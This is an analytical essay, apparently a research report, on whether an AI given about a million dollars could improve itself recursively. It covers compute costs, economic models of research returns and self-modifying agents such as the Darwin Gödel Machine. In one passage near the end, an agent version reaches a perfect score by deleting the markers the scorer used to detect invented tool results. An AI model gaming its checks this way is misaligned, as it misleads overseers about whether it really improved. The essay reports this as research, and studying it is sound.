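Buying tokens may be cheaper than renting a machine. According to Metro Libre, Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens written by Kimi K3.1 Pro and $2 per million read. DeepSeek charges $0.60 per million tokens written by V4.1 Flash at off-peak times (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). At that price, 44 billion tokens would cost about $26,000, plus the charge for reading. A project should therefore buy tokens for research assistance and rent a machine only when it needs to work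 on the weights.

If all 70 sessions did research, the remaining 225,000 GPU-hours would give each of them about 3,200 GPU-hours a year for experiments, equivalent to using one H100 for a little over a third of the year. The project could therefore propose many more ideas than it could test.

### Changing the software around the model

The cheapest thing to change is the software that turns a model into an agent, including its instructions, tools, memory and rules for when to stop. Chen, Wang and Qu call this the harness in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). An agent can read and edit it like any other program, and some experimental agents already rewrite their own code. The changes last from one task to the next without any training.

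Better software can make a model run much faster. Nodul's first two-chip arrangement produced 5.4 tokens per second in each of 20 sessions. The engineers then recorded which experts the model used most, kept those in the chips' fast memory, and moved the rest to the server's ordinary memory. Together with later refinements, this made the model nearly seven times as fast, though the first arrangement was poor. The best placement of experts depended on the work. Switching from a placement based on general tasks to one based on programming sessions raised the speed by 62 per cent.

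A harness can also improve answers by having the model write several drafts, test them and revise the best. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which using extra computing for search and revision helped more than using a larger model. They also cite evidence that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse. A harness therefore helps most when it can run a program, check a proof or find errors in some other way.

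### Further training

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful methods more likely. DeepSeek used it to turn the base version of DeepSeek-V3 into a reasoning model called R1. In a *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of this step at $294,000, for 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 each. That was about 5 per cent of the GPU-hours V3 had needed. In a version that used only reinforcement learning, the score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

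At the October 2026 price, the same number of hours on H100s would cost about $403,000. The project could keep its trillion-weight model running for a year, pay for one training run of this size and have about $213,000 left.

A similar gain would probably cost more in 2026. The $294,000 doesn't include the experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model beforehand. R1 also started from a model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, whereas Moonshot has already used it to train Kimi K3.1 Pro on tasks from hundreds of fields, so the easiest gains are gone.

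Further training can improve a model that is already good. Agent Arena ranks models by how well they do in real users' sessions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 0.9 per cent above the average model there, and K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built on K3, scored 5.1 per cent above. Mistral raised Large 4's scores in coding and cyber defence with three more weeks of training.

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. For each weight, the usual method also stores a more precise copy, the latest correction and two running averages, about 16 bytes in all. A trillion weights would need 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s. Renting those would use up the remaining $616,000 in about 47 days. A technique called LoRA needs far less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

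Training also needs a reliable way to score the attempts. According to Chen and colleagues, models that train on their own output improve at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but get worse at tasks where it can't. A model that judges its own work may learn to get higher scores without doing better work. There are no similarly cheap automatic checks for new AI designs.

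### Making a smaller copy

Distilling the AI into a smaller model can make it cheaper to run. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train several smaller models. One of them, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6 per cent on the mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by reinforcement learning instead, it scored 47. A model of this size fits on one H100 at 8 bits per weight, and renting an H100 costs about $24,000 a year.

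Most of the money would go on the large model's answers rather than on training. If each example is 8,000 tokens long, going through all 800,000 once takes 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 6.4 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about $2,300. Buying the same number of tokens from Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost $64,000. Distillation lets the project run more copies for the same money, but it gives little reason to expect a copy to surpass the model it imitates.

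### Changing the architecture

A new architecture is harder to apply to a finished model. The architecture is the set of calculations that combine the weights with the input, and training finds weights that work in those calculations. If the calculations are replaced, the old weights usually stop producing sensible answers.

Developers can replace parts of a model if the new parts learn to do the same job. When Moonshot developed K3.1 Pro from K3, it swapped some of the layers that compare every token with every other for layers that need less computation. In RADLADS (2025), Goldstein and colleagues converted the same kind of layer in a model with 72 billion weights for less than $2,000, and the quality stayed close to the original. Both conversions made long texts cheaper to process, but training a part to imitate its predecessor doesn't by itself make the model more intelligent.

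Larger changes to a model usually require training it again. For V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek (2026) combined a new architecture with new pre-training methods. Even modest new models cost several times the million-dollar budget. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that the American company spent roughly $20 million on a model with about 400 billion weights, which it trained on 2,048 B300 chips for 33 days. Kimi K2 reportedly cost about $4.6 million to train, though The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* traces that figure to a single unnamed source.

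The million dollars can therefore pay for a better harness, some further training, a smaller copy and perhaps a partial conversion. If the scenario's redesign is a fundamentally new architecture, most of the savings from starting with a finished model disappear, unless the new design is far cheaper to train.

### What it would mean for an AI to understand itself

The seed AI that Yudkowsky described in 1999 understands its own source code. A language model's code is short and often public, and an AI can learn the architecture by reading the developer's technical report. Knowing the code and architecture is enough to make all the changes described so far. Engineers make them without knowing what individual weights do, and an AI with the same skills could too.

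However, most of a language model's abilities come from its weights, which nobody can read like a program. Interpretability researchers try to work out what calculations the weights perform, and they have largely succeeded in a few very small networks. In 2023, for example, Nanda and colleagues found that one such network had learned to use trigonometry to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock.

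Large models are much harder to understand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced some of its answers. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of calculations to estimate the sum and another to find the last digit. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse.

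When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the carry-the-one method that children learn at school. This explanation, which it had presumably learned from human text, did not accurately describe its own calculations.

Another Anthropic study from 2025 tested self-knowledge more directly, by inserting the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asking whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. That shows some self-knowledge, but it is far too unreliable to guide a redesign of the weights.

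An AI trying to understand its own weights would have to study them from outside, as human researchers do. It could run many sessions at once, work around the clock, and test its explanations on copies of itself. But a human team using the same AI as an assistant would have most of these advantages too.

### Learning better algorithms from language models

On If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares argue that studying existing models could lead to much cheaper AI. Even if governments banned new language models and large data centres, people could still examine the inner workings of existing models. They might learn enough about how intelligence works to invent algorithms that need far less computing. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to ban such research and to let a person own no more than perhaps eight H100s without monitoring.

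If the argument is right, an AI starting from a finished model has a better way to improve than trial and error. A language model is also much easier to study than a brain, because researchers can read every weight exactly, repeat an experiment as often as they like and remove any part to see what changes.

Understanding a model's inner workings can help people design a better one. Anthropic's researchers had found small circuits in language models, called induction heads, that recognise a repeated pattern and continue it. In 2022, Fu, Dao and colleagues used tasks based on these circuits to find out what a rival architecture lacked, then designed one called H3 to supply it. A version of H3 that kept two layers of the standard kind predicted text slightly better than a standard model of similar size. That gain is far smaller than the thousandfold saving that Byrnes expects from a new kind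 of AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares say only that such insights are possible "in principle", and don't estimate how large the savings would be. The savings depend on what the weights contain. If they hold a few general methods of reasoning in a wasteful form, someone who extracted the methods could write a much smaller program. If they mostly hold facts and thousands of special-purpose tricks, as Hanson's view of intelligence suggests, there may be little to extract. The two examples of addition don't settle the question. An ordinary program adds numbers with far less work than either network, but programmers knew how to write it long before anyone looked inside the networks.

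A small project could afford much of this work, because interpretability experiments mostly involve running a model rather than training one. Testing the AI's ideas for better algorithms would cost more. The remaining $616,000 would pay for about 60 training runs at $10,000 each. Each run would use about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Runs that small could reveal a huge improvement but might miss one that appears only in larger models.

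## Whether software can keep improving on a fixed budget

Sixty training runs are very few if an AI has to find every improvement separately. The scenario assumes that each improvement also makes the AI a better researcher, so later runs achieve more than earlier ones. But researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

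### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron could split an atom, which released more neutrons. Such a reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. This average is called k, and at k = 1.0006 the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because a few neutrons came out late. If all the neutrons had come out at once, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

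For an AI, k would measure how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky describes a "fizzle" in which ability grows only with the logarithm of the work put in. With base-10 logarithms, a million hours of work would produce 6 units of ability. If the AI used those 6 units to do six more hours of work, its ability would rise to about 6.000003.

He tentatively attributes a middle position to Hanson, with k slightly above 1. People have long reinvested their discoveries, yet the world economy has grown roughly exponentially without exploding. Replacing brains with chips might speed up growth, perhaps enough for the economy to double every 1 to 12 months. But a single AI would contribute only a tiny part of the world's progress in computer science, so it would gain far more from others' work than from its own.

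This is a serious objection to the idea that a small project could outpace the rest of the world. In half a year, Anthropic used $6.5 billion of computing for training, research and free users, which is 6,500 times the budget in the scenario. The project would have to make thousands of times more progress per dollar to keep up with that one company, unless it could copy most of what the company found.

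Yudkowsky defends a k well above 1. He argues that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took for the previous step, so better minds don't seem to require exponentially more effort. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves faster neurons or larger brains, while an AI could improve its own equivalents. He calls the evolutionary comparison incredibly oversimplified. It is also weak evidence about software, because brains grew larger over the same period. In his example of an intelligence explosion, the AI may buy or steal vastly more hardware, which a fixed budget rules out.

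### How progress speeds up or fades

Economists usually describe research with an equation of this form:

growth of A per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the quality of the software, measured so that doubling it lets the same chips do twice as much research. R is the research effort, and δ sets the overall speed. λ is 1 if researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's work, and lower if they do. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

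If AIs do all the research on a fixed set of chips, R grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so as the software improves, the rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ ÷ β, which is the number of times software quality doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles. If r is below 1, progress slows down even when AIs do all the work, contrary to I. J. Good's view that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

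In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this with AIs that each write one research paper a month. Every doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AIs. Progress fades if each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, and accelerates if it needs only one and a half times as many.

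| Doubling | AIs at work | Fading: papers | Fading: time | Accelerating: papers | Accelerating: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

These cases correspond to r = 0.63 and r = 1.7. Ideas get harder to find in both, but in the accelerating case the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. That can't happen on real hardware, so r would have to fall at some point.

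If extra AIs don't duplicate each other's work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 30 days and r = 3, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If r = 0.7, they take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows, but the five doublings still produce about a 30-fold improvement in under a year.

### Estimating r

One way to calculate r is to divide the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses yearly growth of 2.5-fold in efficiency and 2.4-fold in the staff of leading laboratories. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, so r is about 1.07.

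Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1. They assume efficiency doubles about every six months and measure effort by the number of human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability* lists their range as 1 to 4. It also quotes central estimates from other studies: 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models.

The choice of efficiency rate can reverse the answer. With the same growth in staff, the 1.57-fold yearly gain from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* gives an r of about 0.5. A threefold gain gives 1.3 and a sixfold gain gives 2.1. A claim that r is above 1 is therefore hard to judge without knowing the efficiency rate used.

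The result also depends on how research effort is measured. Laboratories' computing for experiments grew along with their staff, so counting only staff may credit them with discoveries that also required more computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counts both. It assumes that research inputs and efficiency each grow threefold a year, which makes the return exactly 1. At that value progress neither speeds up nor fades, so a small error in either rate would change the conclusion.

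*Efficiency vs Capability* adds the condition that the AI has to take over more kinds of research task as well as become cheaper to run. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. The paper objects that this would let some number of first-year students outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In its own model, people do the tasks the AI hasn't taken over, and they hold back overall progress if the AI takes those over too slowly.

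The paper reports 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Progress accelerated in 49 per cent of them, though the paper warns that this figure isn't a probability. Efficiency was the weaker link in 80 per cent.

His model has a fixed staff of human researchers, whereas the AI in the million-dollar scenario works alone. Under the same equations, research stops if any necessary task is left undone. The AI would have to do every kind of task from the start, or pay people to do the ones it couldn't.

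### When the money runs out

Eth and Davidson keep the number of chips fixed but let them run for as long as necessary, whereas a million-dollar project has to finish before its money runs out. On rented chips, a doubling that takes 35 per cent longer also costs 35 per cent more. The table shows how much progress a million dollars buys in their model if the first doubling costs $100,000 or $1 million.

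| r | First doubling costs $100,000 | First doubling costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 doublings, or 32-fold | 1 doubling |
| 1 | 10 doublings, or about 1,000-fold | 1 doubling |
| 1.2 | no limit in the model, for about $920,000 | 1 doubling |
| 3 | no limit in the model, for about $270,000 | 1 doubling |

The price of the first doubling therefore matters as much as r. An r of 3 does not help a project that runs out of money after one doubling. People debating the scenario often discuss only r, because the models mostly concern companies that can keep paying.

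The first doubling could take a great deal of research, because r counts doublings of all past research. Eth and Davidson calculate that this doubling would take 0.26 times as much research as that total if r is 3, and 1.69 times as much if r is 0.7. They expect AI companies to do this research with enormous numbers of AIs. In 2025, the chips needed to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. The machine costing $384,000 a year in the earlier example could serve about 70 sessions.

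As a hypothetical example of what the thinking might cost, suppose all the relevant research so far amounts to 10,000 person-years, and an AI writing 20 tokens a second works as well as a good researcher. A working year of 2,000 hours would take 144 million tokens, which cost $1,440 at Kimi K3.1 Pro's price of $10 per million. The first doubling would cost about $3.7 million if r is 3 and $24 million if r is 0.7. At DeepSeek's off-peak price of $0.60 per million tokens, the same work would cost about $220,000 and $1.5 million, respectively.

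The resulting range includes the million-dollar budget, but it is probably too optimistic. Eth and Davidson note that the first AIs able to do all the work might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, which would make the doubling thousands of times more expensive. The example also leaves out the cost of experiments.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

A researcher with plenty of time and few chips can plan more carefully, drop weak ideas early and run small tests instead of large ones. At some point, though, only an experiment can show whether an idea works. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily thinking and computing can replace each other. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of computing, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress no matter how much the researchers think.

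Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a standard formula from economics, the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, K is the computing used for experiments, L is the thinking done by people or AIs, and γ is the weight given to computing. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table sets γ to one half and keeps K at 1 while L grows.

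| σ | Effort with 10 times the thinking | Effort with 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

With σ = 0.5, unlimited thinking can at most double the research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that progress on a fixed amount of computing can then explode only if ideas get easier to find as the software improves. They consider that fairly implausible, since that would mean even a fixed number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion. With σ above 1, r has to be larger than 1, as in the simpler model.

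To estimate σ, they collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how the companies' use of computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A strong shift towards computing would suggest that it can easily replace labour.

The estimate was 2.58 when they measured computing in FLOP, so computing and thinking looked like good substitutes. When they measured it by the number of experiments close to the size of a frontier model, the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

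The same history can give both answers. In a simplified example, suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a laboratory uses 100 times as much computing per researcher. Measured in computing, the elasticity is ln(100) ÷ ln(10) = 2. But if the laboratory's frontier models also become 100 times larger, each frontier-sized experiment costs ten times as much. The laboratory still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before. Labour has become cheaper relative to experiments, but the laboratory hasn't replaced any experiments with labour, so the elasticity measured in experiments is zero.

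The data can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The assumed share is also doubtful, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on final training runs. The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements.

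Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed set of chips could run increasingly many of them. This helps if researchers can keep testing models of the same ability. But if every test has to be close to the size of the largest model the project can train, the number of tests stays the same, because better algorithms improve the test models and the final model equally.

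The dispute therefore depends largely on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If results from runs a thousandth of the size also hold for large runs, the same computing is enough for a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a single gain of this kind helps but doesn't remove the bottleneck. An AI that kept getting better at predicting large runs from small ones might remove it.

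### What the project could test

If the whole budget of 5 × 10²³ FLOP went to experiments, it would be enough for either about 5,000 runs of 10²⁰ FLOP or about one run the size of GPT-3. But the same money also has to cover the AI's thinking. The last column of the table assumes that the AI spends $200 on planning and analysing each experiment, which buys 20 million output tokens from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

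| FLOP per experiment | Computing cost | Experiments without paying for thinking | Experiments with $200 of thinking each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | $1.90 | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| 10²⁰ | $190 | 5,000 | 2,600 |
| 10²² | $19,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | $570,000 | 1 | 1 |

Cheaper AI researchers would help a great deal with tiny experiments, where nearly all the money is spent on the researchers' thinking, but they would hardly make a difference for runs of 10²² FLOP. Compute therefore limits some kinds of discovery much more than others.

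Small improvements are also harder to confirm than large ones, because identical training runs with different random starting points give slightly different results. If the results typically vary by 1 per cent, an improvement of half a per cent takes about 60 runs of each version to detect reliably. At 10²⁰ FLOP per run, the project could afford about 40 such comparisons, even if it spent nothing on the AI's own thinking. A tenfold improvement would be obvious almost immediately. A small budget is therefore less of an obstacle if Yudkowsky is right that progress needs a few deep insights. If Hanson is right that most innovation consists of many small steps, a million dollars would buy little progress.

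*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI will help most with work that is easy to check, such as making inference faster, and less with new architectures. Some of the easier work offers only limited gains. Programmers who raise a chip's utilisation from 40 per cent to 100 per cent gain a factor of 2.5 and cannot raise it further. AI agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model also made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

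The paper also shows how a single component that the AI can't improve can end a burst of progress. Suppose half the cost of training comes from parts that the AI can improve and half from parts it can't. Making the first half a thousand times cheaper cuts the total cost only by about half. Anyone who assumes the whole system is improving as fast as the first half will predict explosive growth when progress is about to stall.

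### Hard limits

Some critics argue that self-improvement must stop whatever the value of r. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the limits. Physics restricts how fast any computer can run. Some tasks also have a perfect solution. Computers have solved draughts, for example, so even a superintelligence couldn't play it better. For other problems, better answers may require more hardware.

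Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best. But they point out that nobody knows how much better it would be than the first AIs that can do AI research. The existence of the human brain makes it unlikely that physical limits would stop improvement below human level. Genewein and colleagues also expect growth in practice to level off in an S-shaped curve, at an unknown point.

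In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), the data scientist Sebastian Benthall treated intelligence as the ability to predict the world. He used a mathematical model to show that an AI can improve its predictions only so far by rewriting its own code. After that, it needs more data or more computing. This is a stronger objection to a secretive, self-contained AI than to one that runs experiments, because experiments produce new data. But experiments cost money, so the project's budget limits how much new data they can provide.

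Existing systems also depend on outside checks to improve, such as programs that verify their answers. Chen and colleagues point out that a system that also changes its own standard of success has no such fixed check, so its changes may no longer be improvements.

Acceleration may also be temporary. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the research productivity gained from each improvement with the rate at which research gets harder. Gains amplify each other while the ratio of the first to the second is above 1. In his example, research becomes harder as the software approaches the limit of its basic design. If the ratio starts at 1.5 and each improvement helps by the same amount, amplification ends a third of the way to the limit. A new design could start the process again.

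In Burtsev's simplest model, a small budget slows progress but doesn't change whether the ratio is above 1, so it doesn't rule out self-amplification. Each improvement also takes time to reach the next version of the AI. With a ratio of 1.5 and a three-month development cycle, the effect of an improvement takes at least five months to double, however many chips the project has.

Burtsev also finds that a group of laboratories can accelerate together even when none could alone. For example, if each of two laboratories has a ratio of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries, the combined ratio is 1.1. This supports the view attributed to Hanson, because research as a whole could accelerate while progress in an isolated project slowed. A small project could benefit by reading published work, but it would then be following the others.

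### Is AI progress already sustaining itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, gives a rough answer for the leading companies. It measures ability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and asks how much each extra point has to speed up research for progress to accelerate without more computing or staff:

1. The return to research is 1, because efficiency and research inputs both grow about threefold a year.
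2. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points.
3. Each extra point therefore has to increase research effort by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.
4. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a rise of about 16 points. That is ln(4) ÷ 16, or about 9 per cent per point.

On these figures, the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. Productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over the same 16 points, rather than fourfold, to reach the threshold. According to the paper, even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from a survey in which staff judged their own productivity.

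However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. The paper suggests the benefit per point is growing, and it doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests AI has become much more useful in research, but it also means research inputs may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. If progress hasn't sped up to match, the return to research is below 1.

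These figures describe companies that spend thousands of times as much as the project could. Unlike a project with a fixed million dollars, a company can also use the income from a better model to buy more chips, so its progress may accelerate even if software improvements alone wouldn't be enough.

Efficiency may also have improved more slowly for small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues, quoted in the paper, estimate that it rose 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold for frontier ones. If research inputs still grow threefold a year, the 1.5-fold rate lowers the return to research from 1 to 0.37. Each extra point would then have to increase research effort by about 42 per cent instead of 15.

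## What self-improving systems have achieved so far, and at what cost

Researchers have built AI systems that rewrite their own software, speed up the training of other models or carry out whole research projects. Most of the experiments with a published price cost less than $25,000. To judge whether a million dollars could produce a superhuman AI, we also need to know how large the improvements were and whether each one made the next easier to find.

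### An agent that rewrites its own software

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a version that tests its changes instead. It starts with a deliberately basic programming agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. The agent can change its tools, instructions and working methods, but not the weights of the language model. Each round has four steps:

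1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. A second language model reads the record of a task that the agent failed and proposes one improvement.
3. The agent writes the improvement into its own code.
4. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and it joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software. The starting agent had solved 20 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The successful changes were fairly ordinary, such as replacing a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, or making several attempts and having another model choose the best.

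The SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, so a million dollars would pay for about 45 such runs. Testing one version on 60 tasks cost $350, and about 41 of the 80 new versions worked well enough to reach that stage. Testing them therefore cost at least $14,000, nearly two-thirds of the total, which an estimate covering only the writing of improvements would leave out.

The gains also came entirely from changes to the software around the model. OpenHands, an agent that human programmers built around the same language model, solved 51 per cent of the same SWE-bench tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine started from a poor agent and roughly caught up with existing human work. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining the model itself to future work because it takes so much computing.

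Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the starting agent. The improvements in the agent developed on Polyglot carried over much less well, with a gain of only about one percentage point on either of two other models.

### Does the better agent make better improvements?

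A system can improve many times without any recursion. To identify recursion, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes asking whether a change that the system keeps affects how it produces the next improvement. The cost of successive gains is only a rough guide to whether the system has become a better researcher. Even if it has, the next gain may cost more because the system has already found the easy ones. A fairer test is to give the old and new versions the same job and the same budget.

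Suppose an agent makes a training program 20 per cent faster, improves its own tools, and then makes the program another 15 per cent faster. To test whether the new tools helped, researchers give the 20 per cent faster version to the original agent, with its old tools. If the original agent also finds a 14 per cent gain, the new tools made little difference. If it finds only 5 per cent, the modified agent has become better at making improvements.

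In a similar comparison, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the modifications, so no improvement could help with later ones. This version still reached 39 per cent on SWE-bench, so 19 of the 30 percentage points gained in the full experiment needed no recursion. On the smaller set of Polyglot tasks used for this comparison, 14 of the 24 percentage points gained needed no recursion.

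The other 11 points on SWE-bench, which only the full run gained, are the best evidence of recursion in the experiment. The improved agents also made fewer fatal mistakes. About 51 per cent of the new versions could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent made all the changes. But the full run cost $12,000 more than the version without recursion. That is about $1,100 for each of the extra 11 points, compared with about $530 for each of the first 19, so recursion raised the final score without making progress cheaper.

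Self-modification can also make an agent worse at repairing itself. When the researchers removed the archive of earlier versions and had the system always modify its latest working version, the score reached only 23 per cent. One bad change made every later improvement harder, and the system could not return to an earlier version.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its own rules for choosing which agents to develop. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly improved the archive and the selection of agents, and have largely neglected the step in which an agent edits its own code. In that step, an agent usually learns from a single attempt at a single task. Two successors come closer to recursion. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, rates an agent partly by how well its descendants do. Hyperagents, the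 other successor, can also rewrite the part of the system that makes the improvements.

Such systems are still rare. According to Chen and colleagues, nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey concern improvement against a fixed outside standard. They also mention a problem called "scientific amnesia", in which an automated researcher gets better results from one project to the next without learning anything about how to do research, so the next project would be no easier.

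### Gains that level off or exist only on the test

These experiments have become much cheaper. For *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), Ren, Rong and colleagues reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with a cheap model from DeepSeek for about $45. They compared it with the Huxley-Gödel Machine and their own method, ELITE. Both older systems use test scores to decide which agents to develop. ELITE makes seven separate changes to the same agent, reads the resulting code and combines the changes that fit together. It checks that the new program runs, but doesn't use test scores.

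All the systems worked on the same 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. Ren and colleagues then tried the finished agents on two other sets of tasks. The last row shows a variant of ELITE that keeps whichever of the seven changed agents scores best.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | none |
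| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | $8 |
| Variant that keeps the best scorer | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% | not given |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained nearly 27 points on the tasks it had practised on but lost slightly on the others. Those losses are too small to mean much, but a real improvement in programming should have raised all three scores. The variant that kept the best scorer did better than any other system on SWE-bench Pro and slightly worse than the starting agent on Polyglot. Although that result comes from a single run, it fits the same pattern. Anyone who reads only the first column would greatly overestimate how much these agents improved.

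Most of the progress also came early. In an ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined, the first successful update raised the score from 60 to 81.7 per cent. Four further updates added only 5 points, or three tasks out of 60, and two of those updates temporarily made the agent worse. Progress was steadier with the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. Six updates raised the score from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent, and scores on the other two tests rose by 8 and 6 points. The last three updates together added only two solved tasks.

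At these prices, money doesn't limit such experiments. A million dollars would pay for more than 20,000 runs of the cheap Darwin Gödel Machine, but if the resulting agents all stopped improving near the same score, 20,000 of them would be little better than one.

A system can also raise its score by interfering with the test. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers tried to stop the agent from inventing results for tools it hadn't used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented results. The researchers could see this because they had recorded every change to the code. An AI working alone would have to detect that its score no longer measured improvement, or it would keep spending money on changes that didn't make it better.

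### Making training faster

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on programs other than its own. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), language models write variations of a program, and a scoring program, usually supplied by the user, rates them. The best variations become the starting point for the next round. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication routines among AlphaEvolve's applications.

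Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one important routine 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1 per cent. It had also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google AI chip, and its scheduling method recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity. The company did not say how much the searches cost.

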